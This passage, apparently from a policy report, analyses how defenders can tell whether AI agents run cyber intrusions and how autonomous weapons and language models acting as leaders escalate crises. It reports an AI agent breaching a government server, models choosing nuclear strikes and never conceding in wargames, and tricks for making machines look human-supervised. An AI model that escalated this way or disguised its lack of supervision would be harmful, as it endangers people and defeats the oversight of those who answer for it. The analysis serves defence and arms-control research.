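Only 45 of the 92.5 alerts, or 49%, are correct. An alert still raises the chance that an agent is responsible from 5% to about half. That is enough to decide which intrusions to examine first, but launching a counterattack on that basis would be reckless.

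The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common agents are. If agents ran half of the 1,000 intrusions, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. If agents were as rare as Reworr and Volkov found, the detector would raise more than 400,000 false alarms while catching seven of the eight suspected agents. Alerts may therefore become more trustworthy simply because agents become more common, provided the agents don't also get better at hiding.

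A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an independent test with the same error rates checked all the alerts, about 40 real agents and two or three false alarms would remain, so 94% of those alerts would be right. But a busy script resembles an agent in both pace and stamina, so testing for both adds little over testing for one. Planted text adds more because a script cannot understand it.

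Suppose that 10 of the 50 agents have no supervisor and people direct all the other intrusions. The 92.5 alerts would include about nine unsupervised agents. If analysts could judge supervision correctly 70% of the time, which is probably generous, they would label about six of those nine as unsupervised. They would also give that label to 25 intrusions that people were directing, so only one in five of the labels would be right.

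### Should the rules depend on the answer?

Given these error rates, it would be a mistake for rules of engagement to allow a stronger response to unsupervised machines on the grounds that they are more dangerous or that no person is making the decisions. An adversary could also easily exploit such rules by making its machines appear supervised. It could program its agents to wait ten seconds between commands, or have its drones transmit a signal that nobody listens to. If a force instead reserved its gentler response for unsupervised machines, because their attacks might be accidents, the adversary would have a reason to hide its operators.

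Rules based on effects avoid most of this. Soldiers would ask what the attack is about to damage, how soon, and who else their response might hurt. If a drone is ten seconds from a barracks, a gun should have the same permission to fire whether or not the drone has a remote pilot. It does matter whether anyone is aboard an aircraft, because the American exemption for automatic defences covers objects and not people. But radar and cameras are much better at detecting that than at identifying who is in charge. Staff can likewise disconnect a computer that is sending out secret files without knowing who or what is controlling it.

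American forces may also defend themselves against hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. Crews judge intent mainly from conduct, such as a jet's course and speed, because they can't read the pilot's mind, and they can judge a machine the same way. The Medicare breach shows the limits of such judgments. What the agent did on the server would have justified blocking it and repairing the flaw at once, but not punishing whoever had sent it.

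Evidence about supervision is more useful for decisions that can wait or that do little harm if they are wrong. A network defender who suspects that an intruder is an AI agent can plant misleading text for it to find, and loses almost nothing if the intruder is a person. A government that suspects a malfunction can call the other side and ask. Before it retaliates, it should seek better evidence of what somebody ordered, such as intercepted messages, recovered software or a developer's logs, even though a state is legally responsible for its machines whether or not anyone ordered the attack.

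Some of that evidence could come from AI companies. PM&C recommends that Australia consider making them report incidents of this kind within a fixed time. This would have helped Services Australia, but not a defender facing a Chinese or Russian military laboratory. Australia also ordered its departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Fixing those systems will protect them from spies, criminals and stray research agents.

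## Do fast machines on both sides make escalation more likely?

Fast machines on both sides make escalation more likely if they answer each attack with a stronger one, but speed may end a clash sooner if they answer with a weaker one.

A defender usually can't tell in time whether anyone ordered an attack, so its machines may respond to an accident as they would to a deliberate attack. If the other side's machines then respond, the two sides could be in a serious fight before either government hears about it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars", a term that recalls the sudden market crashes that trading software has caused.

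### Fifty seconds at sea

Suppose two rival fleets of uncrewed boats meet, and one boat fires a shot by mistake. That shot has an intensity of 1. The fleets then take turns responding under one of two rules.

| Responses so far | Time at 5-second intervals | Time at 1-hour intervals | Intensity if each response is 1.2 times the last | Intensity if each is 0.8 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
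| 0 | 0 s | 0 h | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 s | 2 h | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 25 s | 5 h | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 50 s | 10 h | 6.2 | 0.11 |

Speed determines how long leaders have to intervene, but not whether the fight grows or dies down. If a minister needs ten minutes to reach a phone, responses at five-second intervals would allow 120 of them before she could call, though the boats would probably run out of ammunition before then. At hourly intervals, she could call before the first response. After ten responses, the fight has grown sixfold under one rule and shrunk to about a tenth of its size under the other, whether those responses take 50 seconds or ten hours.

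A fight can grow even if neither side follows an aggressive rule. If both fleets respond in kind, but their sensors overestimate every attack by 20%, each response will be 20% larger than the last.

One side's restraint can be enough to stop the growth in intensity. If one fleet responds to each attack with 1.2 times the attack's intensity and the other responds with 0.8 times, intensity falls by 4% with each pair of responses. If the second fleet responds with 0.9 times instead, intensity rises by 8% per pair. The more restrained fleet also has to keep responding with less force than it receives, which its commander may not accept for long.

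Real fights are less regular than this example. Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes two dangers that the example leaves out. A machine programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a pause as a chance to attack, even if the enemy meant it as an offer to talk. And a government's leaders might decide to strike first, before any machine has fired, because they fear losing quickly to the enemy's machines.

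### RAND's wargame

In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of a wargame set in a future East Asia. China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

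The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the game move by move. China followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. These were the first deaths in the game, and Wong says that after them "it was a different game". China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

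RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems did cause inadvertent escalation. In its account of the game, however, speed seems less important than two other causes. The Americans could not work out what China's AI was trying to do, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed craft at little risk. The side that had left most decisions to people made the deadliest move, sinking the submarine. Earlier in the game, Japan and the United States had set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched.

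RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in danger, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in danger. In its wargame, Japan and the United States mostly had the safer arrangement, but they ended up reacting to China's moves. The game was played once, with one group of players, and nobody appears to have replayed it with people making every decision, so it is more useful for finding ways a crisis could escalate than for estimating how likely they are.

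### Language models as leaders

Researchers have since run crisis games in which language models play governments. These games test planning software rather than weapons. The models take turns or answer single questions, so the games can't show what happens at machine speed, but they help show what response rules the models tend to follow.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose most, from 10.15 to 26.02, in a scenario that began without conflict. That is a 156% increase, not the 256% given in the paper. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while about 7% of the actions chosen by a version of GPT-4 without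 safety training were nuclear attacks. Developers replaced all these models long ago, but the contrast suggests that training can change how a model escalates.

To judge such results, we need to know what people would do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to three GPT models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players recommend rules for a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires, causing casualties among the militia, and the players plan what to do next.

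Of the teams of human experts that chose de-escalatory actions before the misfire, 65% chose aggressive ones afterward. The models did so 73% to 86% of the time. GPT-4 had the lowest figure, and its difference from the experts could be due to chance. The models made much the same choices whether the researchers described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A staff officer who asked one of these models how a cautious rival would react might therefore have got the same answer as for a reckless one.

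*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four exercises, three of which had a second round. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, perhaps partly because of how the scenarios developed. But while the closest model matched 54% of the students' choices in the first round, no model matched more than a third in the second. Officers who come to trust a model because it agrees with them early in a crisis may find that it agrees less often as the crisis gets worse.

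### Payne's nuclear games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the actions were concessions, but no model chose one in 329 turns, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

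GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadlines limited how many turns were left, not how long the model could think, so they resemble ultimatums more than machine speed. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to represent a misfire or an unauthorised act, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with one, though the model had already chosen extreme nuclear actions. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. An accident is therefore most dangerous when a force has already escalated close to all-out war.

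*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) used a different method and found much more restraint. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

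Repetition explains only part of the gap between the two results. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn comes to about 28% over 16 turns, still far below 64%. The two experiments also tested mostly different models, and Payne's models faced an opponent that kept responding. If the opponent made the difference, single-question tests will miss much of the danger of two machines reacting to each other. Neither experiment compared the models with people.

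### Calmer instructions

Users can change how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word prompt, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting, cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

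These effects are large for so little effort, though they come from one model and ten simulations per setting. Even with the de-escalation instruction, the countries kept escalating, though less than without it. The score on the last day was 6.5, more than twice the average for the whole game.

Elbaum and Panter also gave all eight countries the same instruction, so their experiment can't show whether a restrained model would calm an aggressive one or lose to it. That matters because an army can write instructions only for its own model. The experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, either. Payne's games suggest that a restrained model may lose. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, where it was restrained, and won six of eight under deadlines, where it was not.

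Rivals would find this restraint as hard to verify as any other limit in software, and nobody has a method for verifying it yet, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### Flash crashes and circuit breakers

Financial markets have much more experience than armies with fast machines that react to each other. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. Its software was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. That increased trading volume, so the company's software sold faster.

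The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day at its lowest point, and most of the fall took only minutes. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. American exchanges now also have circuit breakers that halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the market falls by 7% in a day.

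In both the crash and the fight at sea, fast machines followed response rules that made things worse. But an exchange can stop everyone at once, and nobody can do that to American and Chinese weapons. Each side could stop only its own machines, and the other might use the pause to attack. Traders also want the market to open tomorrow, whereas an army may be trying to destroy its opponent. Finally, a missile strike can't be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of that day's trades.

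A better model for armies is the automatic loss limit that a trading firm puts on its own software. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Such a limit would have helped even if no other firm had one.

### How autonomy might calm a crisis

Some writers think autonomous weapons make escalation less likely because they keep soldiers out of danger. An article in The Forge describes this argument but concludes that the weapons are destabilising. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he said was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He would have found restraint much harder to justify if the aircraft had carried a crew.

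However, a government that can fight without risking its soldiers may fight more often. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons lower the political cost of an offensive war and so make small conflicts between comparable powers more likely, and that these conflicts could grow. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 10% chance of starting a war and the loss of a drone only 2%. If rivals shoot down ten drones where they would have shot down one crewed aircraft, the chance of war rises from 10% to about 18%. Using drones therefore lowers the chance of war only if governments don't take many more risks with them.

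Automatic defence might also reduce the pressure to strike first. A commander who expects incoming missiles to destroy his launchers has a reason to fire early. If automatic guns and interceptors can protect the launchers, he can wait to find out whether the attack is real.

The same defences can make a first strike more attractive, depending on what they protect. If two countries each have 100 missiles, and interceptors around their cities that can stop 20, a full attack by either would get 80 missiles through. But a country that strikes first and destroys 80 of its rival's missiles on the ground faces only 20 in return, and can stop them all. Defences around launchers and command posts are therefore more reassuring than the same defences around cities.

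People can also escalate a crisis. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, 94% of the human teams that began aggressively also chose aggressive actions after the misfire. Removing machines from a crisis would give these teams more time, but they might use it to plan a bigger attack.

### Rules of engagement

A commander cannot choose how the enemy responds, but can keep the force's own automatic responses from exceeding the attack. The simplest way is to let machines fire automatically only at incoming weapons. A lull in enemy fire also should not trigger an automatic advance, because the enemy may be trying to end the fight.

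RAND's wargame suggests setting a separate approval threshold for attacks that would cause the first deaths. An officer who can approve an attack on an uncrewed boat might need a minister's approval to sink a crewed submarine. The decision that Japan and the United States made in the game would still be possible, but political leaders would have to make it knowingly.

A force can benefit from such limits even if its rival has none. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about how uncrewed craft can avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats. This fits the example at sea, where one fleet's weaker responses were enough to calm the fight. The argument is less convincing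 once a war has begun and holding back means losing ground.

Leaders may be tempted to loosen the rules to look tough. Players in RAND's game changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which leaders program "red lines" into their drone fleets during negotiations, a small violation sets off an excessive counterattack, and neither side can back down without looking weak. The players' behaviour makes the beginning of this scenario plausible. A government that wants to show resolve could instead send a crewed ship, which RAND thought might deter an enemy better than an uncrewed one.

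Some of these limits may come about without a formal rule. Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior American officials to restrict fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation.

### Pausing counterattacks

A military circuit breaker should stop counterattacks and leave defences running. If it stopped everything, an enemy could trigger it with a small provocation and then attack freely. In the example at sea, a fleet that stopped firing back after the fourth response would hold the intensity at about 2, if the other fleet was only responding to it. If the other fleet kept attacking, that would be evidence that the fight was not an accident.

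The pause has to be long enough for someone to use it. The five-second trading pause in Chicago worked because trading programs and their owners were ready to buy again. Two governments would need at least minutes to find out what happened and call each other on a hotline. The short delays proposed for individual strikes would help an operator look at a target but would be too brief for a president to stop a war.

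A fixed expiry time could be dangerous. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that planning software might recommend a drastic attack as the last chance to act approaches. Before using such software, an army should test it in the same crisis with no deadline, a distant deadline and a close one. Officers should know whether its advice changes sharply before they ask it to plan around an ultimatum.

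### Nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. But software can influence the person who decides, and current models give inconsistent advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and neither in others. A president who saw only one answer would not know that asking again might produce a different one.

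Asking a model the same question many times and showing the full range of answers would reveal this instability, but it would not make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often. That is a strong reason to keep language models' recommendations out of nuclear decisions altogether, even when a person makes the final choice.

Conventional weapons can also cause a nuclear crisis. Laird imagines NATO using autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to repel an invasion of the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces may rely on some of the same systems, so Moscow could think NATO was trying to disarm it. Militaries should therefore not let any machine acting alone attack radars and command posts that nuclear forces may rely on, even if these are lawful targets and easy to recognise.

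*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country whose missile submarines are safe at sea does not have to launch within minutes of a warning, however fast the enemy's machines are. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.
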